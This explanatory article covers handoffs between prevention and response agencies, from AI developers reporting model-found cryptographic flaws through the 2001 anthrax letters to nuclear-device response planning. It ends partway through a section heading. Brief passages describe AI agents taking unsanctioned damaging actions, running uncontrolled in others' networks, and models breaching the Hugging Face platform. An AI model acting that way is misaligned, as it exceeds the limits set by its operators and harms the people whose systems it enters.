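# Handoffs between prevention and response organizations in AI-enabled incidents

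## Who prevents, who responds, and what passes between them

In emergency management, a handoff is the passing of information, evidence, control or lead responsibility for an incident from one organization to another. Handoffs happen because the organization that first notices a danger often lacks the legal power or skill to deal with it. For example, a hospital laboratory may recognize a rare infection that only a health department can trace to its source. Artificial intelligence has added a new kind of first observer, the company that trains the model. That company may be the first to see that a customer is misusing the model or that the model has broken the limits its operator set, but police, cyber agencies and emergency managers are responsible for protecting people.

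A mild example came at the end of 2026. In a joint statement with its competitor OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies could not fix the problem themselves because the weaknesses lie in the mathematics, and everyone who relies on the affected methods has to move to newer ones. So they told the US government and worked out with officials what to disclose and when. On December 2 federal agencies warned the public and urged a faster move to the newer methods. Three days later the companies confirmed that the warning referred to their findings.

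The public got a muddled message. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the NSA issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

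Four things can pass in a handoff, and any of them can be missing even when the others are received. They serve as a checklist for the incidents that follow.

| Part | What to ask | The cryptography findings |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Who told whom, and when? | The companies told the US government "promptly", but will not publish exact dates of discovery |
| Information and evidence | What did the receiver get, and could it use it? | Officials know of the weaknesses; the public does not know which algorithms they affect |
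| Control | Who can stop or isolate the source? | The companies can lock away their models and notes, but only the operators of affected systems can change them |
| Lead responsibility | Who decides, and who speaks for the response? | Federal bodies issued two notices on one day, and they differed |

Organizations hand over information and evidence together, but the two have different uses. Information helps people act immediately, even if it is partial or secondhand. Evidence has to stay intact until an investigator or court can examine it, which may mean leaving a machine or room untouched when a rescuer would rather clean it up. Whoever owns the source of the incident usually keeps control of it, regardless of who leads the response.

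### The organizations

Eight names, or kinds of organization, recur in what follows.

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigates federal crimes and leads the work of stopping terrorists inside the United States.
- The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in 2002, coordinates the federal side of domestic emergencies.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an agency of DHS, helps organizations protect and restore their computer systems.
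- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), also in DHS, organizes federal relief when states and cities cannot cope alone.
- The Department of Energy supplies the scientists who search for nuclear devices, assess them and help make them safe.
- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the federal public health agency that tracks outbreaks and advises state health departments.
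- AI developers, or AI labs, are the companies that train frontier models, and they hold the records of what those models did.
- AI testing institutes are government bodies that evaluate advanced models, such as the US center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the UK AI Security Institute.

None of the organizations on the list is an emergency service for AI. A separate section covers the roles that the US government gave them in 2026. The older arrangements for terrorism come first, because American officials have argued for thirty years about how to connect prevention to response.

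### Crisis management and consequence management

In the 1990s the US government divided its work on terrorist attacks into crisis management and consequence management. The FBI led crisis management, which meant finding and stopping the attackers and gathering evidence. FEMA led consequence management, which meant protecting people, restoring services and giving relief.

The April 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people and left a site that was a federal crime scene as well as a disaster area, so both jobs had to be done there. FEMA opened a regional operations center within an hour, and the first search and rescue teams arrived within 14 hours. The relief effort went well, according to *Combating Terrorism* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO (then the General Accounting Office). But FEMA's later review found that unclear authority and roles had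 impeded decisions.

Two months after the bombing, President Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-39* (1995), or PDD-39, a secret order since declassified. It already contained several parts of the checklist. On notice, it required police forces to pass any information about terrorism to the FBI promptly, and the FBI's director to issue warnings about domestic threats. On control, it required the Defense Department and the FBI to keep plans for removing or destroying weapons of mass destruction in terrorists' hands, and the Energy Department to be able to send out its Nuclear Emergency Search Team. On the lead, it had the FBI manage the scene and FEMA support the Justice Department "until such time as the Attorney General shall transfer the Lead Agency role".

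That clause is the original handoff rule of American counterterrorism, and several later documents worked out what it meant in practice. Under FEMA's *Terrorism Incident Annex to the Federal Response Plan* (1997), the FBI "may notify" FEMA of a significant threat, which left the decision to the FBI. The FBI also chose which agencies joined its side of the work. Its reports were "law enforcement sensitive", so information from the investigation reached the relief effort only through a few FEMA liaison officers with access. They had to read the reports, guess what might change their colleagues' relief plans, and forward only that.

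In January 2001 six federal departments and agencies published the *United States Government Interagency Domestic Terrorism Concept of Operations Plan* (CONPLAN). The signatories were the FBI (for the Justice Department), FEMA, the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services, and the Environmental Protection Agency. The plan tied their actions to four threat levels that the FBI would set. At the level of a credible threat, agents would concentrate on preventing the attack while relief agencies made plans and moved supplies into position. Once an attack with a weapon of mass destruction had caused mass casualties, public safety would come first. The plan also ranked eight priorities for scarce resources, with saving lives first and catching and prosecuting the perpetrators seventh.

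The split had a legal basis as well as a practical one. Federal law gives the federal government primary authority to prevent and respond to acts of terrorism, but gives state and local governments primary authority over the consequences, with federal help on request. So an FBI commander at a bomb site acts on federal authority, while a FEMA official at the same site is there to assist a governor. Moving the lead from the FBI to FEMA therefore also shifts primary authority from the federal government to state and local governments.

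According to GAO's September 2001 *Combating Terrorism* report, the Attorney General would transfer the lead once agents had met their law enforcement goals, no immediate threat remained and the crisis work was no longer necessary. The Attorney General had to consult the heads of the FBI and FEMA but made the decision. Because the Attorney General supervised the FBI, the organization giving up the lead had more influence over the timing.

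This arrangement suited a slow plot that agents discover in time. Scott Glick, a former director of preparedness and response in the Justice Department's National Security Division, has pointed out that PDD-39 implied a sequence, with the investigation first and the relief afterwards. But GAO noted in a footnote to its March 2001 report that crisis management and consequence management run at the same time when an attack comes without adequate warning. In Oklahoma City, the bomb was the first notice anyone had, so there was no earlier phase for the FBI to lead. When both jobs start at once, agencies may still pass the overall lead between them, but they also need to exchange information every hour while neither has finished.

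### What the 2003 order left apart

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved FEMA and parts of several other agencies into the new DHS. On February 28, 2003, President Bush signed the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003), in which he declared that the government would handle the two kinds of work as "a single, integrated function". The directive made the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incidents. The Secretary would coordinate federal resources if another agency asked for help, if overwhelmed states or cities asked for it, if the President ordered it, or if more than one federal agency had become substantially involved, as happens in almost any serious incident.

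Bush's order brought less integration than its wording suggests, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would coordinate people who still answered to someone else. The order left the Attorney General in charge of investigating terrorism and of coordinating the police work to detect and disrupt it. Every agency kept its existing legal powers, the military kept its own chain of command, and state and local authorities normally kept initial responsibility for managing incidents. FEMA carried the Attorney General's role into the law enforcement annex of the national response plan that followed.

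Robert Roller, a planning chief at FEMA, wrote in the journal Domestic Preparedness that the Secretary of Homeland Security had no means of directing other departments. DHS sent its own "principal federal officials" into the field alongside the federal coordinating officers whom the President appoints under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law. In Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the principal federal official reported to the Secretary and the coordinating officer to the President. According to Roller, the official review afterwards named the conflict between the two roles as a significant contributor to the loss of life. Congress objected, and the program ended. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, the Homeland Security Secretary acted as spokesperson while the Department of Health and Human Services held the legal powers, which also led to confusion.

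In 2016, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44), which gives the lead for incidents outside the Stafford Act to the agency with the most legal authority over that type of incident. That agency must name a senior official, set objectives and speak to the public. But Obama left HSPD-5 in force, so a DHS-led response falls under two different sets of expectations. The government also shared PPD-44 with only a few agencies at first, and some officials who had to follow it could not read it. Obama's cyber directive of the same year, PPD-41, put the pursuit of the attacker and the help for victims under different agencies.

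The division of federal responsibility for prevention and response remains unsettled. In a March 2025 executive order, the White House called the government's preparedness "functions" overlapping and overbroad. The order also started a review of all national preparedness and response policies, according to a House Republican Policy Committee summary. *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* (Hersher, 2026) reports that David Richardson, who worked to eliminate FEMA while he led it in 2025, now says the administration has abandoned that goal. Representative Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, wants to break DHS into standalone agencies, she told DiMolfetta (2026) in *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation*.

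### The case for separate mandates, and against

The simplest argument for assigning prevention and response to different organizations is that they require different skills. Interrogating a suspect and running a shelter call for different people, and an agency that does both may neglect one. Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff made a similar argument in 2005 when he proposed limiting FEMA to response and recovery. He told a House committee that FEMA's general preparedness work had been more of a distraction than an enhancement (Bea 2005, *Organization and Mission of the Emergency Preparedness and Response Directorate*). Hurricane Katrina struck after he announced the plan in July but before it was due to take effect on October 1, so the failures of that response neither support nor refute his argument.

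Independence is another reason to separate investigation from response. Whoever runs a response has a stake in how it looks, and the owner of the failed system has a bigger one. A separate investigator can ask why nobody acted sooner. This is a practical concern with AI because the company whose model caused the incident usually holds the logs. For example, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI itself reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' breach of the AI platform Hugging Face.

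Confidentiality also complicates the handoff. Glick explains that relief preparations during a live threat are delicate because a terrorist, unlike a hurricane, may react to them. If trucks and medical teams appear in a city, the attacker may change tactics or choose another target. Investigators therefore have reason to tell few people, and those who are not told will prepare late.

One argument against dividing prevention and response among separate organizations is that they coordinate poorly. GAO counted more than 40 federal agencies, bureaus and offices with some part in combating terrorism. In its September 2001 report, GAO concluded that scattering the coordinating functions among them limited accountability and hindered unity of effort. Three years after the FBI had agreed to produce a national threat assessment, it had made only limited progress, while other agencies kept spending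 money without one. Several agencies ran similar training programs for local responders, who found the overlap confusing and frustrating. Another objection is that a clean division of labor assumes a moment when prevention ends and response begins, which a sudden attack may not provide.

GAO wanted a single point of leadership in the Executive Office of the President, above both crisis and consequence management, rather than a merger. It warned that a new combined agency still would not contain every function the work required. The CONPLAN's signatories had started from a similar premise, that no single body, public or private, has both the authority and the expertise to act alone on the hard questions. If so, a merger moves the handoffs between organizations but does not remove them. Events after 2003 support this, at least for the American government, where Congress gives powers to individual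 agencies and a presidential directive cannot take them back.

Putting people from both sides on one team while keeping their mandates separate has been more promising. Glick describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Strategic Group, an FBI-led crisis team in which FEMA runs a unit for consequence planning. Relief planners in the group can follow the investigation as it develops and judge which preparations would reveal it. Glick holds that only this group made integration possible in practice, but he advised the FBI on setting it up and cites no real attack that has tested it.

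### AI developers as the first to notice

The 1995 arrangements were based on the expectation that a government agency would usually spot the danger. Intelligence services watched for plots abroad, the FBI watched for them at home, and the Energy Department could search for a nuclear device. These methods find people and materials. A dangerous ability in an AI model, by contrast, first appears in a test inside the company that built the model, often before release, when outsiders have nothing to examine.

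Cryptography is an example of how quickly this has become a working role. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI knew of weaknesses that led federal agencies to warn the public. In the joint statement, the two companies explained that they test for such abilities to learn what a model can do before releasing it and to give defenders time.

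Developers also have information about incidents after release. When a user of a developer's service asks a model for help with an attack, the developer has records of the account and the conversation. When an AI agent takes damaging actions that nobody instructed, it may be running on the developer's own computers, in which case the developer has the best evidence and can shut the agent down. In such incidents, the developer can hold three of the four parts of the checklist before any public official has heard of the problem, because it decides whether to give notice, has the evidence and has control.

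A company that detects a threat lacks the powers that a government agency in the same role would have. It cannot search a house, order a quarantine or compel another firm to hand over logs, and it may have commercial reasons to wait. The Rupture Brief expresses unease about this, commenting that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming private to two labs and the officials they consult. AI testing institutes give governments some independent view, but only of the models they get to examine.

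The old scheme had one central handoff, from the FBI to FEMA, because the FBI both received the warnings and led the first phase. When an AI developer is the first to observe a threat, there is an earlier handoff, from the company to the government. A President could order the FBI and FEMA to work together, but a private company is outside that chain of command. The company also has to choose which agency to call, and may have to do so while it is still unsure what it has found. Different agencies handle a flaw in cryptography, a customer who seems to be planning a murder, and an AI agent running uncontrolled in someone else's network.

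## The 2001 anthrax letters, a criminal case and a disease outbreak at once

In the autumn of 2001, less than a year after six federal agencies published the CONPLAN, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Anthrax is a bacterial disease. Spores that enter a cut cause skin anthrax, which antibiotics usually cure. Spores that reach the lungs cause inhalation anthrax, which killed about half the people who caught it that autumn despite intensive treatment.

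GAO's *Bioterrorism* (2003), a review of the public health response, reports 22 cases, 11 inhalation and 11 cutaneous, and five deaths, all from inhalation anthrax. Nine of the 22 people infected were postal workers. Two of those who died, Joseph Curseen Jr. and Thomas Morris Jr., worked at the Brentwood mail-processing center in Washington, which stayed open for nine days after two of the letters passed through it.

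The FBI and the health agencies needed the same facts for different purposes. The FBI wanted to find the sender and preserve the letters as evidence for a trial. The CDC and the local health departments wanted to know who had breathed in spores, because antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them early enough.

### From Florida to Brentwood

*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan et al., 2002) reports that the illnesses came in two clusters, 13 days apart. The letters investigators recovered were postmarked September 18 or October 9. GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a review of five contaminated mail facilities, contains the fullest account of what officials did between those dates and afterwards.

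On October 2 a Florida hospital admitted an employee of American Media, publisher of the National Enquirer. Palm Beach County's health department began tracing the source the next day, about 36 hours before it received confirmation of anthrax. The patient died on October 5. Investigators came to suspect a contaminated letter, though nobody ever found one in Florida. On October 12 the county began offering antibiotics to the postal workers most likely to have handled the company's mail, three days before laboratories confirmed spores in any post office. The department's director told GAO that the only risk of acting at once was criticism for wasting public money.

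On the same morning, a high-speed machine at Brentwood sorted the letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, and nobody at the center noticed anything wrong. Dewan, Fry and colleagues later used the envelope markings to place the sorting between 7:05 and 7:30 (*Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001*, 2002).

An aide opened the Daschle letter on October 15. The powder was visible and the letter identified it as anthrax, so nearby staff received nasal swabs and a three-day supply of antibiotics. At the mail center near Trenton, New Jersey, where the letter had entered the postal system, the state epidemiologist told workers that day that the chance of catching anthrax from an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal".

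Also on October 15, scientists at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, which analyzed the powder for the FBI, told other agencies in a conference call that it was "weaponized". CDC's liaison officer at FBI headquarters passed this on to CDC colleagues within hours. On October 16 the Army scientists replaced the word with "professionally done" and "energetic" because they had no experience with weapons material. All four Brentwood workers who developed inhalation anthrax felt their first symptoms that day.

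The Postal Service was uneasy about Brentwood and ordered tests there, although CDC thought them unnecessary. On October 18 a local hazardous materials team ran two quick tests, both negative, and a contractor took samples for a slower laboratory analysis. The Postmaster General held a press conference in the building, with an FBI deputy director present, and assured workers they were not at risk of inhalation anthrax. In New Jersey, CDC confirmed skin anthrax in a letter carrier, and the Postal Service closed the Trenton center. CDC did not consider skin anthrax a reason to close a building, but state health officials wanted the center empty so they could test it.

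Late on October 19 a Virginia hospital admitted a Brentwood worker with suspected inhalation anthrax. CDC staff visited Brentwood the next day and, according to postal officials, told them there was no reason to close the plant unless laboratories confirmed the case. The plant manager toured the building with a CDC doctor who wore no protective clothing, which the manager took as a sign that the building was safe.

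Confirmation came on October 21. The Postal Service closed the mail-processing floor, and health officials began handing out antibiotics. One Brentwood worker died that day. Another went to a hospital, where doctors judged his chest X-ray normal and sent him home. He returned on October 22 and died. The contractor's positive laboratory results arrived the same day.

The table shows what each organization had on the evening of October 19, when Brentwood still had two days of work ahead of it.

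| Organization | What it knew | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Army laboratory | The powder in the Daschle letter was extremely fine | FBI approval to discuss its results with others |
| FBI | The Army's observations on particle size, received that day | The fact that the envelopes were porous, which it learned on October 23 |
| CDC | The general description of the powder; skin anthrax among New Jersey postal workers; a suspected inhalation case from Brentwood | The particle sizes, which it asked the FBI for that day |
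| Postal Service | The Daschle letter had gone through Brentwood; the two quick tests were negative | The Army's results and the laboratory results from its own building |
| Washington health department | Someone had opened an anthrax letter at the Capitol | An official description of the powder; its director read "weaponized" in a newspaper |
| New Jersey health department | Postal workers at Trenton had skin anthrax | The news that Florida had given postal workers antibiotics a week earlier |

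The FBI and CDC still disagree about when CDC received the particle-size results. FBI officials told GAO that they briefed CDC's liaison on October 22. The liaison remembered the briefing as October 24, a day after the Secretary of Health and Human Services heard the results. GAO could not determine which date was right, because participants often kept no record of who told whom.

### Why officials thought the mail was safe

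CDC expected a sealed letter that leaked to cause skin anthrax at worst, so it recommended gloves and hand washing. No postal worker had fallen ill in the Florida and New York incidents, and in a natural outbreak the early cases usually reveal how a disease spreads. The letters had also reached their addressees taped shut, so the addressees looked like the people in danger. Published research suggested that spores clump together and that a person would have to inhale thousands of them to fall ill. Before the Brentwood mail center closed, the Postal Service asked for nasal swabs and medicine for workers there, but health officials replied that neither was necessary.

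In a deliberate attack, unlike a natural outbreak, someone can change the agent on purpose between releases. CDC researchers later concluded that the October letters probably held a preparation that spread through the air more easily than the one in the September letters.

The negative quick tests strengthened the mistaken belief. CDC considers such tests unreliable for anthrax, and the team took only two samples, so it may have missed the contaminated spots. Later, 27 of 39 vacuum samples from Brentwood tested positive.

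Of the recovered letters, only the Daschle letter, which was evidence in a criminal case, could have corrected the belief in time. Too little powder remained from the NBC letter to measure the particles, and the FBI judged the New York Post letter unsuitable for the same test. The Leahy letter was not found until November 16, in a drum of Capitol mail that the FBI had sealed on October 17. Seizing that mail protected Leahy's staff.

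Evidence needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held it, so that a court can be sure nobody has tampered with it. An Army official also told GAO that, under an agreement with the FBI, Army laboratory staff could not discuss their results without the FBI's approval. According to a former Postal Service executive, someone from the laboratory later telephoned to apologize for the delay. The powder had to stay under guard, but an official could have reported by telephone that it was unusually fine.

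The FBI had reason to be careful about who knew what. In 2008 the Justice Department named Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the same Army laboratory, as the sender. Ivins had died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

The FBI shared some information with other agencies through liaisons. An FBI section chief testified that CDC's liaison practically lived in the section's offices, and from October 17 the Postal Inspection Service, the Postal Service's own police, had a liaison there too. Both told GAO that the FBI generally kept them informed. But they could pass on only what the FBI gave them, and the postal liaison started two days after the first conference call about the powder.

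Other handoffs failed for reasons unrelated to the FBI. New Jersey's epidemiologist found that the CDC team sent to help the state did not seem to know what CDC had learned in Florida. He learned only a year later, from a CDC publication, that Florida had treated postal workers on October 12 and had preliminary positive tests from post offices the next day. Most local emergency plans covered cooperation between health departments and police, but GAO found that few had anticipated working with the Postal Service. Some health officials first met the environmental and military teams during the response.

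It was also unclear who was in charge. Formally, the FBI was responsible for crisis management and FEMA for consequence management, but CDC told GAO that the lines of authority were very confusing and that nobody had clear responsibility for coordinating the response. Postal managers complained that people in the early discussions could not always make decisions. In New Jersey, state officials advised Trenton workers late on a Friday afternoon to see their own doctors. The local mayor overruled the plan and found a hospital to treat them, and the Postal Service paid the $618,000 bill in June 2002.

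### Would faster sharing have closed Brentwood sooner?

Several officials believe that more information would have changed their response. CDC told GAO that it would probably have made different decisions in some places had it known more about the powder in the Daschle letter. New Jersey's epidemiologist said that, had the state known about the news from Florida, it would very likely have tested the Trenton center at once and might have urged closing it and treating the workers at greatest risk. Finding spores there would have been a strong warning about Brentwood, since the same letters had gone through both buildings.

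The dates limit how much the Army's results could have helped. The letters passed through Brentwood on October 12, and the four workers fell ill on October 16. The laboratory gave the FBI its observations on particle size on October 19. If the FBI had called CDC within the hour, Brentwood might have closed two days earlier, still too late to prevent those four infections. A warning could still have reached the hospital that sent a dying man home on October 21, and could have spared his colleagues two more days in the building. Dewan and colleagues think that some spores stayed in the air until the closure, and that the antibiotics given afterwards probably prevented many more cases. Dull, Wilson and colleagues (2002), in *Bacillus anthracis Aerosolization Associated with a Contaminated Mail Sorting Machine*, found spores in the air beside the sorting machine after the center had closed, though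 at low levels whose danger they could not estimate.

CDC also had some of the information in time but did not see what it meant. It heard the anthrax described as "weaponized" on October 15 and did not change its advice. Particle size mattered because small enough particles could pass through the envelopes' paper, but the FBI had no measurement of the paper's pores until October 23. The Postmaster General testified that officials took more than a week after the Daschle letter was opened to put these facts together.

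A hoax letter shut a government building in Ottawa before the attacks, and a Canadian defense laboratory then tested what happens when someone opens an envelope containing harmless substitute spores. Its report, *Risk Assessment of Anthrax Threat Letters* (Kournikakis, Armour and colleagues, 2001), warned that envelopes with unsealed corners could also endanger people who handle mail. CDC was apparently unaware of the study early in the crisis, according to Bioterrorism Watch's *Winds of war* (2002). Better sharing might not have changed CDC's mind, because the Canadians had seen spores escape from closed envelopes without measuring how many, and the American letters had tape on them. In a brochure for emergency crews, the same laboratory rated the risk from an unopened letter that was not leaking as "extremely low".

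Some of the danger was not known to anyone. The last person to die, an elderly woman in rural Connecticut, had received no first-class letters from the facilities known to have processed the contaminated envelopes. Griffith, Mead and colleagues (2003), in *Bioterrorism-related Inhalational Anthrax in an Elderly Woman, Connecticut, 2001*, found no spores in her home but found them on 4 of 13 sorting machines at the regional mail center. It took four rounds of testing to find them there. She probably caught the disease from mail that had picked up spores from other mail.

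CDC told the Postal Service that workers faced minimal risk but not how thin the evidence was, and this was probably the most damaging loss of information between the two agencies. Postal managers told GAO that they would have decided differently if they had understood that the advice had limits. In July 2002 a CDC official conceded to a House subcommittee that the agency "clearly did not know what we did not know".

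Officials also disagreed about how much proof they needed before acting. Florida treated postal workers on suspicion, while at Brentwood CDC waited for a confirmed case even after a hospital had reported a suspected one. If officials in Washington had followed Florida's example when the Daschle letter was opened, the workers could have had antibiotics by October 16, the day the four fell ill. That is several days earlier than prompt news of the particle sizes would have allowed, and it would not have required the FBI to share confidential laboratory findings. GAO similarly concluded that agencies facing an uncertain threat to life should choose the course least likely to harm people.

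In October 2001, the Postal Inspection Service received more than 7,000 reports of hoaxes, threats and suspicious mail within weeks, almost 600 a day, and the Postal Service evacuated nearly 300 buildings. Closing all of them until laboratories finished testing would have stopped much of the mail. The case for closing Brentwood was stronger than most, because officials knew by October 17 that a letter full of real anthrax had passed through it.

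### Joint investigations and later alarms

CDC created a permanent post for a liaison to the FBI and built an emergency operations center. In 2003 the FBI, working with health officials and an Army command, published a handbook on joint criminal and epidemiological investigation. In such an investigation, detectives and disease specialists share what they learn from patients and the people around them, and may question them together. For example, if no coworker of a patient is ill, health investigators may be able to rule out the workplace as the source. If several patients attended the same event, investigators can concentrate on that event. Detectives also need to find the source, because the place where people caught the disease may be where the attacker released it.

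The Postal Service named one executive to lead its emergency work and opened a 24-hour watch desk. It planned to install anthrax detectors in 283 mail centers and to evacuate a center as soon as an alarm sounded. After criticism from GAO, it also told its managers to record the health advice they received. But its December 2003 guidance still ordered a closure after a confirmed case of inhalation anthrax without explaining what to do while waiting for confirmation, the position Brentwood had been in on October 20, 2001.

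Apart from exercises, some with simulated plague, the next few years brought false alarms and small incidents but not another outbreak for police and epidemiologists to investigate together. These events tested whether agencies would give notice and act early. On November 6, 2003, the Postal Service closed 11 facilities around Washington after a preliminary positive air test at a Navy mail center. Further tests were negative, and the buildings reopened within two days. When ricin, a poison made from castor beans, turned up at a South Carolina postal facility in October 2003, postal managers were pleased with how quickly the new DHS took the lead.

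The following month, a ricin letter addressed to the White House was intercepted at a mail-sorting site outside the postal system. The Secret Service waited two days after identifying the poison before telling the FBI or the Postal Service. Ricin has no antidote, but a postal manager told GAO that earlier notice would have let the Postal Service monitor its employees' health.

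## A nuclear device in a city, and the roles of the FBI, the Department of Energy and FEMA

During the anthrax attacks, health officials, detectives and postal managers worked out their roles as they went along. By contrast, federal agencies have planned and practiced for a terrorist nuclear attack on an American city for about half a century, although no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear device.

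Planners distinguish two kinds of weapon. An improvised nuclear device is a crude nuclear bomb that a terrorist group might build from stolen material. It could destroy a city center and spread radioactive dust (fallout) for miles. A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, and would contaminate streets but probably kill few people. The FBI would begin both cases in the same way, but only a nuclear explosion would wipe out many of the firefighters, police officers and hospitals that normally start the relief effort.

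### The planned sequence

The main federal plan is FEMA's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex* (2023), which replaced a 2009 plan for improvised nuclear devices. It has a base document and three supplements, including one for suspected or deliberate attacks. The annex covers how agencies coordinate and communicate, and each agency sets out its working methods in its own operations plans.

| Step | Who leads | What the leader needs from earlier steps |
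|---|---|---|
| Tip | FBI | A report specific enough to act on, whoever makes it |
| Search | FBI, with Energy Department search teams | An area small enough to search, and some idea of the time left |
| Disablement | FBI, with Energy and Defense Department specialists | The exact location, and a site nobody has disturbed |
| Evacuation or sheltering | Mayors and governors, with FEMA's help | Word that a threat exists, where it is and how long they have |
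| Detonation | Surviving local responders; FEMA coordinates federal help and the FBI investigates | The place of the explosion, a forecast of the fallout, and supplies already near the city |
| Relief | States, with FEMA coordinating federal help | Measurements showing which areas are safe to enter |

Officials cannot wait to see whether disablement works before they start evacuating people, because a failure may leave them no time. The table lists evacuation after disablement, but evacuation depends on the tip and on whether the FBI passes it on.

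Federal planners call a terrorist threat imminent when they have a warning that it is credible, specific and impending. They expect such warnings from intelligence agencies, the police or the public. An AI company that noticed a customer planning an attack would have to report it as a member of the public.

In the 1990s, FEMA took the lead only after the Attorney General transferred it to the agency. Congress gave FEMA a firmer role after Hurricane Katrina, according to *Emergency Management* (Jenkins 2008), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee. A 2006 law added acts of terrorism to FEMA's basic mission and gave the agency primary responsibility for key parts of federal preparedness and response. After a detonation, FEMA could start relief at once while the FBI investigated.

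### The Energy Department's scientists

Most of the people who would look for a device and help make it safe work for the Energy Department. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, runs the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST), formerly called the Nuclear Emergency Search Team. NEST borrows its experts from the laboratories and plants that design and build the weapons. According to an archived NNSA fact sheet, a deployment can be as small as five technical advisers.

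NNSA's *Operations*, an archived page on its emergency work, distinguishes search from "render safe". Search means detecting nuclear or radiological material. Rendering a device safe means gaining access to it, diagnosing how it works, disabling it and then disposing of the parts.

The Energy Department's scientists have the instruments but no police powers, so they cannot obtain a search warrant, question a suspect or close a street. The FBI can, and it also has the tip, so it decides where and when the teams go. President Clinton's 1995 order established this arrangement, and President Bush's 2003 order kept it. The *Terrorism Incident Law Enforcement and Investigation Annex* (2004) to the national response plan lists the Energy Department among six departments and agencies with primary responsibility for parts of the police response.

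NEST also works after an explosion. According to the Department of Energy, NEST's components include a team that measures radiation from aircraft, a consequence management program and several forensic teams. Debris may help investigators trace where the material came from, and relief workers can use measurements of the same contamination to learn where they can go. The same experts can therefore advise the FBI before a detonation and relief officials after it, so no one has to pass technical knowledge to new scientists during the emergency.

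However, the FBI's control over the early phase can keep technical findings from officials who need them. In 2001 the Army laboratory needed the FBI's approval before it could discuss the anthrax powder with anyone else. NEST's scientists could likewise know what a device could do to a neighborhood but need the FBI's approval before telling the mayor.

The teams and the FBI work together regularly, whereas the agencies in the anthrax case mostly had not. NNSA's *NEST* (2026), a blog post about that summer, describes team members monitoring crowds at major public events alongside the FBI and the Secret Service. The team members are looking for real threats, but the deployments also let the people involved learn each other's habits before an emergency.

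### Secrecy and early warning

A terrorist who learned of a search could set the device off early, so the FBI has good reason to tell few people. But those responsible for the later steps want early warning. Hospitals need time to free beds, FEMA needs time to bring supplies within reach, and a mayor who hears of the threat only after attempts to disable the device have failed can do little for the people nearby.

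In 2022, Scott Glick, a former Justice Department official, proposed a way to manage this conflict. In *Integrating Preparatory Consequence Management and Law Enforcement Operations*, published in HSToday, he points out that federal plans call for the prevention and response sides to set joint priorities but do not explain how to do so before an attack the public does not know about. The usual instinct in disaster relief, to "go big, go early", could reveal the search.

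Glick's method starts by bringing police, relief planners, health officials and private companies together, well before any threat, to list every preparation they might want to make. They then divide each one into four phases:

1. alert, when people learn they may be needed
2. staging, when they assemble and load equipment
3. deployment, when they move to or near the likely site
4. employment, when they start work.

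The group agrees on a default rating of how likely each phase of each preparation is to alert the attacker: unlikely, likely or highly likely.

Some preparations to treat burns, for example, are more visible than others. Telephoning specialists to put them on call would probably attract no notice, while loading trucks in another state might cause some talk. Parking those trucks beside a stadium would be conspicuous, and opening treatment tents would be even more so. Planners could begin the less visible steps at once and delay the others until the FBI agreed or the danger became too great to wait.

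The ratings cannot simply be added up. Glick warns that several discreet preparations may become obvious if they happen in the same place at the same time. Some preparations also depend on others. In a biological attack, medicine in a nearby warehouse is useless until there are people to hand it out, so planners have to count distribution time as well as delivery time. If the news leaks, a public warning that would have been unwise may become sensible within hours. The group should therefore practice the plan and revise it.

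He also wants states and cities to seat their own police and emergency managers together, as in the FBI-led strategy group, which includes a FEMA planning unit. Local help matters because federal teams may be few or far away. The National Guard, for instance, has 57 civil support teams that can identify dangerous substances and advise on what to do.

This method is good for moving supplies but less useful for moving people, which would save the most lives in a nuclear attack. Nobody can evacuate a district discreetly, so an evacuation would get the highest rating in every phase when it would be useful. Glick accepts that response planners may still recommend visible measures despite the rating, and leaves the choice to senior officials. He does not specify which official would decide if the FBI director and a mayor disagreed.

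The argument for a public warning also depends on how much time officials have and how well they know the device's location. With a day and a reliable location, they could evacuate the danger zone. With two hours and only the name of a city, an evacuation order might fill the roads with people who would have been safer indoors. Fallout is most dangerous in the first hours after an explosion, and the standard federal advice is to get inside a solid building and stay there for at least a day unless told otherwise. People nearest the device would still die, but many farther away could survive by following that advice.

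One way to reduce the conflict is to teach the advice before there is any threat, when doing so reveals nothing. Federal planning guidance exists partly for this purpose. FEMA's office for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards led the committee that drafted the third edition of the agency's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2021), with members from the Energy, Defense, Health and Homeland Security departments and the Environmental Protection Agency. A city that has already written its sheltering message and decided who will send it needs much less notice from the FBI than one that has not.

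### The 2010 review of the Justice Department

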